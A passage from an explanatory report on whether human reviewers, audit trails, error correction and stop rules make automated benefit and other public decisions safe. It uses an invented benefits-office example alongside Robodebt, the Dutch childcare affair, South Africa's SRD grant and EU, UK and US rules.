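- Skill, which means knowing both the benefit rules and the system's usual mistakes. An officer who doesn't realise that banks often hold old addresses may treat a mismatch as a sign of fraud.
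- Authority to clear the flag. The officer has little of it if clearing a flag takes a manager's signature and suspending a payment takes one click.
- Independence from pressure to agree with the system. Advice from the UK regulator, which Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarised, was that reviewers should not fear a penalty for overriding it. A target for money recovered could discourage them just as much.

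A reviewer can have most of these and still not carry out a real review. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers that used software to score job applicants. Most of them thought the software only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose candidates by hand. From the evidence it saw, the ICO concluded that the employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. In one case study, the software rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager could read every candidate's answers and had been told in training to review all the scores, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them.

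So within the same hiring round, humans made the decisions about green candidates but not red ones. An employer that checked only how carefully managers chose the successful candidates would have missed the problem. The finding also casts doubt on surveys in which few businesses report automated decisions, since many may be misdescribing their own systems.

Even a conscientious officer can miss an error that doesn't show in the file. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system and neglecting whether the person being judged can question the decision. If the office has lost Ana's tenancy agreement, an officer could study her records carefully and still believe that her rent was £900, when Ana could correct the mistake in a short phone call.

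### The legal line

The legal test is mostly whether a human meaningfully took part in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the EU's top court treated this right as a prohibition in principle in its SCHUFA ruling, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

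The court treated SCHUFA's score as a decision partly because it saw "a risk of circumventing" Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation and the bank's refusal as the decision (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). The case involved two separate companies, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when one office produces a flag and its own officer acts on it. But if its officers suspend payment on almost every flag, the office should expect a court to ask what they contributed.

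Dutch courts have considered that kind of review in cases that drivers brought against Uber. WageIndicator's *March 2021* (2021) describes how Uber used software to detect possible fraud and deactivated a driver's account after two members of its risk team agreed. Although this process was stronger on paper than most human review, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found on the facts in April 2023 that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) recounts that the drivers received a notice accusing them of fraud and lost their income from the platform, with no personal contact. A second reviewer evidently doesn't help if neither reviewer really examines the case.

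In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million after finding a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). That finding makes the case simpler than the 2023 judgment, but less useful to an office that does have reviewers. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber considers the fine disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

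EU law may become more permissive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the new text would let an organisation fully automate a decision even when a human could have made it.

The UK has already made a similar change. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has generally required safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and let them obtain human intervention.

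Human intervention in this sense happens after the decision, when the person asks for it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* warns organisations not to confuse it with human involvement, which happens while they are making the decision. The difference matters to Ana because a later review might restore her money only after she has missed a rent payment, and only if she knows she can ask for one.

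The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It requires anyone judging whether a review is meaningful to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means automated analysis of personal data to evaluate someone. The ICO has more detailed criteria, but only in draft, and in November 2026 its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations declaring that particular kinds of review do or don't count as meaningful.

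The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision falls outside the rules on entirely automated processing if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The process would apparently pass this test even if the officer never opened a file. A benefits office has to meet the stricter standard, but that standard only determines which legal duties apply. The office still needs to find out whether its officers catch mistakes.

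### How people respond to a system's advice

Researchers have studied human review mostly by giving people advice from a computer and counting how often they follow it when it is wrong. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked several hundred online workers to read short profiles of criminal defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Some workers also saw a risk score. Their predictions were still less accurate than the score alone, and they were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the score's. Seeing the score also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

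The experiment shows that a person using a score can do worse than the score alone, and can treat groups differently in a way that testing the software wouldn't reveal. But the experiment is early, and its participants were online workers rather than judges, so it can't show how often a trained official would make the same mistakes.

How much effort it takes to disagree with the system also matters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many offices accidentally make disagreeing more work by asking for a written reason only from officers who overrule the system. Asking for a reason either way would remove that bias, but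 officers would have to write more.

Training may make human review more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

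The academy teaches cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, which might explain the result, though the researchers say they can't prove it. The cadets also differed from the public in that they came from one country and volunteered for a few bonus marks, and 44.6% of those invited took part. The researchers had surveyed the public in an earlier study, so the cadets may have had more time to get used to AI. The experiment also didn't test people working through a queue of files late in the working day.

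*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examines why studies of explainable AI disagree. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four didn't. Of the nine, five used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting reoffending. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them unfamiliar work. Three had experts do something close to their real jobs, and found much weaker evidence of the bias. (These add up to ten, so one of the counts must be slightly off.) All four studies that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks.

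This is encouraging for an office with experienced staff, but it comes from comparing different studies rather than experts and novices doing the same task. Most of the studies that found the bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a present fact. An officer checking Ana's rent is doing something closer to the easier task. But experts in a study know that someone is watching, and they have seldom just spent a year on similar cases.

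A more accurate system can make its reviewers less watchful. Lyell and Coiera (2016), quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and its reviewers miss 40% of them, while a better system makes 10 and its reviewers miss 80%. Fewer mistakes get through with the better system, 8 compared with 40, but its reviewers catch only two mistakes in 1,000 cases, so the organisation is relying almost entirely on the software.

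According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people rely on a system more if they see its recommendation before forming their own view, and tend to decide more accurately if they form their view first. The office could therefore show the officer Ana's file without the reasons for the flag, and reveal them only after recording the officer's provisional judgement.

### Four reviewers or one

All of these measures take time, which the office can calculate. If a proper review takes 45 minutes, including a phone call where necessary, reviewing the 7,800 flags would take 5,850 hours a year. If each reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for casework after leave, training and meetings, the office needs 3.9 reviewers, so in practice four. With one reviewer, each case would get about 11.5 minutes.

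Four reviewers would have 6,000 hours between them, only 150 more than the flags require. If one were ill for eight weeks, a backlog of about 280 cases would build up. The team's spare hours would take well over a year to clear it, and the reviewers would feel pressure to hurry long before then.

The default determines what happens to a claim in the backlog. Ziadeh and Knoche reproduce a well-known scale of automation, which distinguishes computers that act only with a person's approval from those that act unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. If payments stop unless an officer objects within five days, a staff shortage turns human review into automatic suspension, even though nobody chose that. The office would instead make some irregular payments during the shortage if payments continued until an officer decided.

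Hiding the flag from reviewers would take still more staff. An officer who sees only flagged claims knows that each one is suspect. If one file in five were an unflagged claim, the officer couldn't be sure, but the office would have 1,950 extra files to review, almost a full year's work for a fifth reviewer. Only about eight of those files would turn out to be irregular, so the office would be paying mainly for better judgement on the flagged claims.

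The next table compares automatic suspension with careful review and rushed review, using the invented figures from earlier: £1,200 saved for each irregular claim stopped, £600 of harm for each sound claim suspended, £30 for each letter, and £300,000 a year for the system. A reviewer's time costs £30 an hour. The careful reviewers clear 70% of the sound claims and mistakenly clear 20% of the irregular ones. The rushed reviewers clear 10% of each, no better than picking files at random.

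| | No review | One rushed reviewer | Four careful reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound claims suspended | 5,880 | 5,292 | 1,764 |
| Irregular claims suspended | 1,920 | 1,728 | 1,536 |
| Share of suspensions that are right | 25% | 25% | 47% |
| Result compared with doing nothing | −£1,758,000 | −£1,657,000 | +£210,000 |

The rushed reviewer overrules the system 780 times a year, but a suspension is no more likely to be right after the review than before it. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of review, even though it could look like evidence of independent judgement in an annual report. The office needs to know how much more often its officers clear sound claims than irregular ones.

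Careful review helps a lot, but more than half of the suspensions still affect people with sound claims. On the same assumptions, sending a letter while payments continue was worth £1,770,000, far more than careful review followed by suspension. If the office can choose, it should switch from suspending flagged claims to sending letters before it hires reviewers to limit the damage. It will still need some reviewers to decide what to do about claimants who don't reply.

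An office that can afford only one reviewer could instead limit the system to flagging the 2,000 most suspicious claims a year, which would give the reviewer 45 minutes for each. Reviewing a quarter of the flags properly and approving the rest unread would take the same number of hours, but the unread cases would be automated decisions.

### When overruling the system makes things worse

People also reject good advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Statistical rules also have a long record of matching or beating experts, which suggests that a reviewer who overrules a good system will often be wrong.

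Even a fairly skilled reviewer can lower accuracy. Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 cases right. A reviewer who catches 60% of its mistakes corrects 30 cases. If the reviewer also overturns 4% of the correct results, that creates 38 new mistakes, and accuracy falls from 95% to 94.2%. A reviewer improves accuracy only by being right in more than half of the cases they overturn, which becomes harder as the system improves.

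For the benefits office this objection is weak, because about three in four of its flags are wrong. Even an officer who picked flags to clear at random would be right to clear about three in four of them. The objection is much stronger for a medical scanner that is rarely mistaken. The objection also treats every error alike. In the example, clearing an irregular claim costs the office £1,200, while wrongly suspending a sound one does £600 of harm. But that harm falls on someone who may not be able to pay the rent, so an office might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy to avoid wrongful suspensions.

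An organisation could let reviewers overrule the system in one direction only. For example, the benefits officer could clear a flag but might need fresh evidence before suspending a claim the system passed. This rule limits the harm a careless or prejudiced reviewer can do to claimants. It doesn't help with the 480 irregular claims the system misses, because no reviewer would see them.

### Which to give up, the reviewer or the system

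Green argues against relying on reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two faults. People mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, as experiments like his own suggest. The policies also make faulty or controversial systems look legitimate, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision. That official can then take the blame for choices that the agency and its supplier made.

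He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm in the decision at all, then produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would be able to review both justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. It makes sense for the agency to bear the burden of proof, since it sets the reviewers' caseload and holds the records that would show how they perform. A strict version of the proposal could be circular, because an agency can't prove that officers review flags well until they have flags to review. A pilot in which payments continue would provide that evidence without putting anyone's income at risk.

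A lack of real review can also lead people to give AI more of the work instead of delaying its use. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back.

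Rojas was discussing agents in terms of IT and security, and didn't propose that they decide who gets benefits. He also set conditions: the agents would have minimal privileges, and the agency would need a good risk framework and continuous monitoring of its networks. At the same event Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, and said "you are still responsible for the consequences".

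Rojas and Green could agree that an agency without enough staff can't provide real review. Rojas would keep the system and limit what it can do, while Green would make the agency justify using it at all. Rojas's approach makes sense where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as in sorting routine IT requests. It doesn't suit a decision to suspend Ana's payment, because her rent is still due on time even if the office can't afford enough reviewers.

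### Testing the reviewers

Before relying on review, the office can test its officers with old claims whose status it has already established through thorough checks. It could mix 100 sound claims and 100 irregular ones into the normal queue, all marked as flagged. The officers would know that the queue included test claims, but not which ones they were. At 45 minutes each, the 200 claims would take all of the 150 hours that a team of four has to spare.

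The office should decide in advance what result it needs. The table's figures for careful review assume that officers clear 70% of sound claims. If officers cleared 80 of the 100, the true rate would plausibly be between about 71% and 87%, which would be a fairly good sign. The office would also need to check that they hadn't cleared many of the irregular claims, because an officer who cleared everything would score 100 out of 100 on the sound ones.

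The test has to use the real workload, because officers may do well with 10 files a week and badly with 40 a day. The office should also repeat the test every few months, since officers who have seen hundreds of correct flags may stop looking closely.

If officers fail because they are short of time or can't see the right records, the office should delay suspensions until it has hired more staff, cut the number of flags or repaired the files, and then test the officers again. If they fail even with 45 minutes a case, complete files and good training, the office has no reason to expect more training to make their review a safeguard. It should reject any use of the system in which a flag and an officer's approval are enough to stop someone's money.

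## Can wrong decisions be found, traced and put right?

Even with four careful reviewers, the benefits office would suspend 1,764 sound claims a year, so it needs a way to put mistakes right after they have taken effect. Six things have to happen in order. In Ana's case, they would be:

1. Someone notices the error. Ana complains that her money has stopped, or an officer checking a sample of suspensions sees that her rent is wrong.
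2. Staff trace the error to a cause, which is that a clerk typed £900 instead of £600.
3. They find everyone affected, including other claimants whose rent the same clerk mistyped.
4. They reverse the decisions and restart the payments.
5. They repair the losses. Ana gets her arrears and the late fee her landlord charged.
6. They stop the error recurring, for instance by making the form query any sudden rise in rent.

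Success at one step can't make up for failure at another. If staff restart Ana's payment without finding the typing error, the system may flag her again next month. If they find the cause but not the other claimants it affected, only people who complain get their money back. And if the office has no power to pay compensation, Ana bears the cost of the mistake even after the office admits it. This is why correction of harm works better as a requirement for going ahead than as one item on a scorecard.

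Small failures at each step also add up. If each of the first five steps worked for nine in ten of the people who reached it, only 59% of wrongly suspended claimants would have their losses repaired. About 2,400 of the 5,880 people falsely flagged each year would be left with unrepaired losses.

Some losses can't be repaired. The office can pay Ana's arrears, but it can't give her back a flat that the landlord has let to someone else. Where a mistake could cost someone their home, their treatment or custody of a child, the office should ask whether the system would be acceptable if nobody ever corrected its errors. If it wouldn't be, the office has to stop errors before they take effect or choose a milder action, such as sending a letter while payments continue. The speed of correction matters too, because a payment that is a week late may cause only worry, while one that is six months late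 may lead to eviction.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian debt system that began in 2015, divided a person's yearly income in the tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while on benefits. Averaging gave them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the system calculated an overpayment for all 13 fortnights on benefits.

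The royal commission's July 2023 report on the scheme found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against those rulings, but it kept using averaging for everyone else.

The process therefore failed at the third step, although the department could easily have found the other people because it knew which debts it had calculated by averaging. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, the same month the Federal Court declared one woman's debt invalid. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from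 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

The government refunded the money and paid another A$112 million under the settlement. In September 2025, after the royal commission had uncovered more about what officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Refunds could not repair all of the harm. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

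### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly between 2005 and 2019, and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. The state paid most of a family's childcare fees and the parents paid the rest. If parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority could demand back the whole year's benefit. In an invented example, a parent who had paid €900 of a €1,000 contribution might have to return a benefit of €9,000.

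From 2013 the authority also used a machine-learning model to choose applications for officials to examine. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score, and officials received high-scoring files with no explanation of the score.

Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule, so appeals could not reverse many of the decisions. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

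Redress has been slow, largely because the authority did not know whom it had wronged. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but nearly 70,000 people had applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023. The government offered victims at least €30,000 each, and officials had to assess each application to decide who qualified and who should get more.

Statistics Netherlands found that 1,115 children of parents affected by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal were taken into care between 2015 and 2020. The count can't show how many would have been taken into care anyway, but where the debt led to a child's removal, compensation can't give the family back the years they spent apart.

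### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It began at R350 a month and is now R370, or about US$23. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) ran two automated checks of their means. It looked for their names in government databases, such as those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance. It also asked their bank how much money had come into their account that month, and refused anyone above the income limit, which later became R624.

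Both checks made predictable mistakes. The databases were out of date, so people could appear as students or workers long after they had stopped studying or working. The bank check treated every deposit as income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit might be a loan or money received on someone else's behalf.

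The High Court of South Africa held in January 2025 that both checks were unconstitutional (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, 2025). The two civil society groups that brought the case submitted 79 testimonies, according to Daily Maverick (2026). The judge called the "fully automated" bank check unfair and unreasonable, and noted that SASSA itself had described it as a blunt instrument in its reports. He also rejected the government's argument that applicants should keep their details in its databases up to date, on the grounds that the databases belong to the government.

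The number of people the checks wrongly refused is uncertain. A 2021 report quoted in the judgment suggested that old unemployment data led to the wrongful rejection of 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. At R350 each, that would be nearly R1.6 billion a month in unpaid grants. When the April 2022 rules began, monthly approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. But those rules also lowered the income limit to R350, so the automated checks can't account for the whole fall.

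Appeals could not correct the mistakes because applicants were not allowed to submit new evidence. A woman whose brother had paid his wages into her account could appeal, but not send proof that the money was his. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups told the court the databases had a 33% error rate and 99% of appeals failed. That failure rate is weak evidence that the refusals were right, since an appeal decided on the same faulty data will usually reach the same result.

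Between 10% and 15% of approved applicants also went unpaid each month. SASSA blamed this on early faults in the system and on people giving wrong bank or phone details.

The court's order would fix the procedure for future applicants. It allows in-person applications and new evidence on appeal, narrows the definition of income, and requires a plan to deal with unpaid grants. It does not require SASSA to reassess the people it had already refused or to pay them arrears. Someone wrongly refused for a year would have lost R4,440 at the current rate, and would still need to find another way to recover it.

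The government's lawyers had argued that no other method could prove people's means as reliably, and that without the bank check the grant would go to people who didn't need it. The judge agreed that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, but not ones that exclude eligible people to save money. The government appealed, and the National Treasury told the appeal court that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. The order also calls for a larger grant and a higher income limit, so this figure is not an estimate of the cost of correcting the errors.

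The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the SRD grant, and the government has paused its plan for a permanent replacement until the court rules.

### Simple rules can do this much harm

Robodebt divided a person's annual income by 26, and the South African bank check compared a total with a limit. Neither rule needed machine learning, and anyone could have followed the arithmetic. The Dutch authority did use machine learning, but only to choose whom to examine. People made the decisions, and a harsh reading of the law turned small shortfalls into large debts.

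An organisation may therefore fail to correct its mistakes even when people can understand how its system works. Critics of Robodebt could explain exactly what was wrong with income averaging, but the government kept using it for years. The cases are also weak evidence about the dangers of machine learning in particular, and much better evidence about organisations that place the burden of proof on claimants, save money when claimants fail to meet it, and treat each successful appeal as a one-off.

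But machine learning would make faults harder to trace. A lawyer could find Robodebt's fault by reading the calculation. If a model had learned from old records that people with irregular earnings often owed money, the same fault could be spread across thousands of numbers inside the model, and staff might find it only by comparing many cases.

### What an audit trail must hold

To trace an error, staff need to know what the system did at the time, which may differ from what it would do now. The audit trail for Ana's claim might look like this.

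| Record | Ana's claim |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Rent of £900, typed by clerk 12 on 3 March; a different address from her bank |
| Model and version | Fraud model 4.2, with the settings in force that day |
| Output | Flagged, with the score and the stated reasons |
| Human action | Officer 7 opened the file for four minutes and approved the suspension |
| Time | Flag at 02:14 on 9 March, approval at 10:31, payment stopped on 12 March |

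The inputs have to be the values the system used. If an officer corrects the rent to £600 and the software overwrites the old figure, nobody can later show why the system flagged Ana. The times matter because they show how long people waited. HMRC couldn't say this about the families whose Child Benefit it had wrongly suspended.

An audit trail lets someone else check that the reasons Ana was given for a decision are true. Staff also need the trail to answer questions that Ana would never ask, such as which other claims clerk 12 entered that week, or whether flags became more common after the supplier installed version 4.2. They could not answer these from the letters explaining decisions to claimants, even if every letter were perfect.

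Keeping these records creates a privacy risk because they contain the same personal details as the claims. If the supplier deletes its copies after 30 days, the office has to move the records into its own storage before then and restrict who can read them.

### Suppliers and chains of agents

A bought system makes wrong decisions harder to trace because the supplier holds much of the evidence. The supplier may update the model without notice or retire the old version, leaving the office unable to rerun Ana's claim. If the system uses a language model, the office also has to save the original output, because the model can give different answers to the same claim.

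The office may also have trouble making the supplier pay for the damage. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, and that these organisations are often less powerful and less able to prevent the harm. It also warned that gaps between regulators leave some people without redress. Before signing a contract, the office should require the supplier to provide copies of the logs, notice of every change to the model and access to old versions, and to pay a share of the cost of correcting errors it caused.

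Errors are also harder to trace in systems made of several agents. Suppose one agent reads Ana's tenancy agreement, misreads £600 as £900, and tells the next agent only that her rent has risen sharply. If the log holds only the last agent's output, it will contain a sensible reason for the flag but not the misreading. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a record they call "decision–action lineage", which follows a decision from the source data to its effects, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another.

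Tracing a wrong decision requires a complete record from every agent that handled the claim. If a claim passes through five agents and each keeps a proper record 99% of the time, about 5% of claims will have a gap in their records. That would affect about 290 of the office's 5,880 false flags each year.

The office can test its audit trail and its staff together before launch. It could enter a wrong rent in 40 invented claims, scatter them through a month of trial work, and see how long staff take to notice the error, trace it and list all 40 claims. If they find only 25, the office should delay the launch until they can find them all. If the supplier won't hand over the records staff need, the office should reject the product.

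### What the law requires organisations to record

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include many decisions about benefits, jobs and credit. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI covered by the EU's product safety laws, such as some medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

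Under Article 12, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs should help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, to monitor it once it is on the market, and to monitor how it operates in use. Reconstructing a decision about one person is not a listed purpose, though good logs would make it easier. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* says the Act also gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A system might therefore comply with Article 12 and still not keep the rent figure that caused Ana's flag.

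Deployers will have to keep these logs for at least six months, as Ben notes on the blog of the software company Grepture. He advises companies to start logging before the deadline because they can't recreate logs later. Six months is short for correcting harm, given that Robodebt lasted more than four years. If the benefits office kept logs for only six months and noticed a fault after nine, it would have lost the first three months of evidence.

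On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The guidance encourages banks to keep an inventory of their models, document them, and compare their outputs with what later happened. Even if a supplier withholds its code, data or method, supervisors still expect the bank to understand the product's design and monitor its results.

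The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on violations of the law or unsafe practices. The guidance defines model risk by "adverse financial consequences", so the loss to a wrongly refused borrower is not its main focus, and it does not cover how to find such borrowers and put things right.

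SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or agents, which the Federal Reserve describes as novel and rapidly evolving, though it still expects banks to choose suitable controls for them. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, another of the supervisors behind the guidance, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. The guidance also leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. It would probably not cover a bank's calculation that divided customers' yearly income by 26. The EU Act might not cover that calculation either, because it defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. An organisation that kept audit trails only for the systems these texts cover could have none for a system like Robodebt.

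Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (21 August 2026), an American federal agency's use of AI doesn't automatically create a record that it must keep. Whether a prompt or an output counts as a federal record depends on how the agency uses it, for instance whether staff relied on it in a decision, shared it or saved it in an agency system.

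If an official stops a payment because of an AI tool's summary of the claim, that is a strong reason to treat the summary as a record. But if the official uses the summary only to write a case note, the summary may be what the National Archives calls an intermediary record, which the agency can destroy once the note exists. If the official copied the wrong rent from the summary into the note and the summary was then destroyed, the mistake would remain without evidence of where it came from.

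The guidance treats audit trails in a similar way. A trail that stays in an AI system is not necessarily a federal record, but it becomes one if the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation. But the agency may not know that it needs to investigate until long after the trail is gone. The guidance doesn't require agencies to delete anything, and it requires their record policies to protect the rights of people affected by their work. An agency that decides about benefits can reasonably conclude that it should keep the full trail until the time for appeals and compensation claims has passed.

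### The benefits office's backlog

Suppose the benefits office starts suspending claims automatically, without reviewers, and nobody checks the results for six months. By then it has suspended 3,900 claims, 2,940 of them because of false flags. If each correction takes two hours, including calling the claimant and working out what the office owes, correcting them all would take 5,880 hours. Four staff work a total of 6,000 hours a year, so this would take them almost a year of full-time work.

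The time needed to clear a backlog is

*T* = *rDh* / *c*,

where *r* is the number of wrong decisions a month, *D* the number of months before anyone notices, *h* the hours per correction, and *c* the staff hours available each month. The office has 490 false flags a month and 500 staff hours.

| Time before anyone notices | False flags | Hours to correct | Time for four staff |
|---|---|---|---|
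| 2 weeks | 226 | 452 | Just under a month |
| 1 month | 490 | 980 | 2 months |
| 3 months | 1,470 | 2,940 | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2,940 | 5,880 | 12 months |
| 1 year | 5,880 | 11,760 | 2 years |

The office has to switch off the suspensions before it starts correcting cases. Four staff can correct 250 cases a month, so if the system kept adding 490 a month, the backlog would grow by 240 a month. Even with the suspensions off, people whose claims were sound would wait about nine months on average, three months before anyone noticed the error and six in the queue.

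These figures also leave out the work of finding the 2,940 wrong suspensions. The office doesn't know which they are, so staff would have to review all 3,900. At 45 minutes each, that would take another 2,925 hours, or about six months' work for the team. If they clear 70% of the sound claims, as careful reviewers did in the earlier example, they will miss 882 wrongly suspended people, some of whom will give up instead of appealing.

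An officer could have found the problem sooner by thoroughly checking 20 suspended claims a month, which would have taken 15 hours a month. Three in four suspensions were wrong, so the first batch would have been enough to reveal it. A rarer fault is harder to catch this way. If it affected 1% of suspensions, a sample of 20 would have only an 18% chance of including a case, so the office would also need to look for patterns in complaints.

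If the office wants to correct everyone's case within a month of noticing a problem, it has to notice the problem within about two weeks of it starting or have extra staff ready. It can work this out before launch. If it can't meet the one-month limit, it should delay suspensions until it can, or send letters instead of suspending people.

### Are uniform errors easier to fix?

A supporter of automation could reply that human mistakes are harder to find and correct. If 20 officers each misunderstand a different rule, the office may have to reread thousands of files to find their errors. Software that applies one wrong rule makes the same mistake every time, so staff can search for the affected cases and correct them together.

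The Australian and Dutch cases partly support this. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts and refund them in bulk. Dutch officials had to work through individual histories of letters, payments and judgements, and were still doing so years later.

But one wrong rule can affect far more people before anyone stops it. Suppose officers make 1,200 scattered mistakes a year and the office finds only 20% of them, leaving 960 people with a permanent loss of £600 each. Suppose a software error instead affects 6,000 people, but the office finds 95% of them, leaving 300 with the same loss. The software does less harm overall if people whose cases are corrected, under either system, lose less than about £73 each while they wait. That seems likely for a delayed parking refund, but probably not for a benefit that pays the rent.

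To correct errors in bulk, an organisation also needs records that contain the right answer. SASSA could easily list everyone it had refused because of a bank deposit, but its records wouldn't show which deposits were wages and which were loans. It would have to ask people, and some would no longer have proof.

The benefits office's false flags also have different causes. Some come from mistyped rents, some from old addresses, and many from claims that resemble irregular ones, so no single search would find all 2,940. But the office can restart all 3,900 suspended payments in a day and sort out the claims afterwards. It would then be paying 960 irregular claims until staff reached them, though nobody with a sound claim would have to wait for their money.

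## Which rules require an organisation to stop, and have they worked?

The benefits office could restart all 3,900 suspended payments in a day, but its managers would have to decide to do it, and they may be the ones who chose the system. In Australia, officials kept using income averaging for years after government lawyers had warned against it. A stop rule reduces that discretion by stating in advance when an organisation must switch a system off.

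### The American rule

The clearest example is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21 that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to US federal agencies. Much of it is about removing obstacles to AI, but it also gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document seven safeguards for every "high-impact" use of AI. If a use lacks them, the agency "must safely discontinue" it.

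Under the memo, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, including their access to jobs, credit, housing or government services. The memo lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including detecting benefit fraud, deciding whether someone still qualifies for a benefit, and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official can rebut the presumption by writing to the agency's chief AI officer, but human oversight alone doesn't take a use out of the category.

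If the invented benefits office were a federal agency, it would have to take the following steps before relying on its system, and keep doing most of them afterwards.

1. Test the system in a way that reflects real use.
2. Complete an impact assessment, which covers the expected benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the costs and the possible harms.
3. Monitor the system for faults and harmful effects.
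4. Train the staff who use it.
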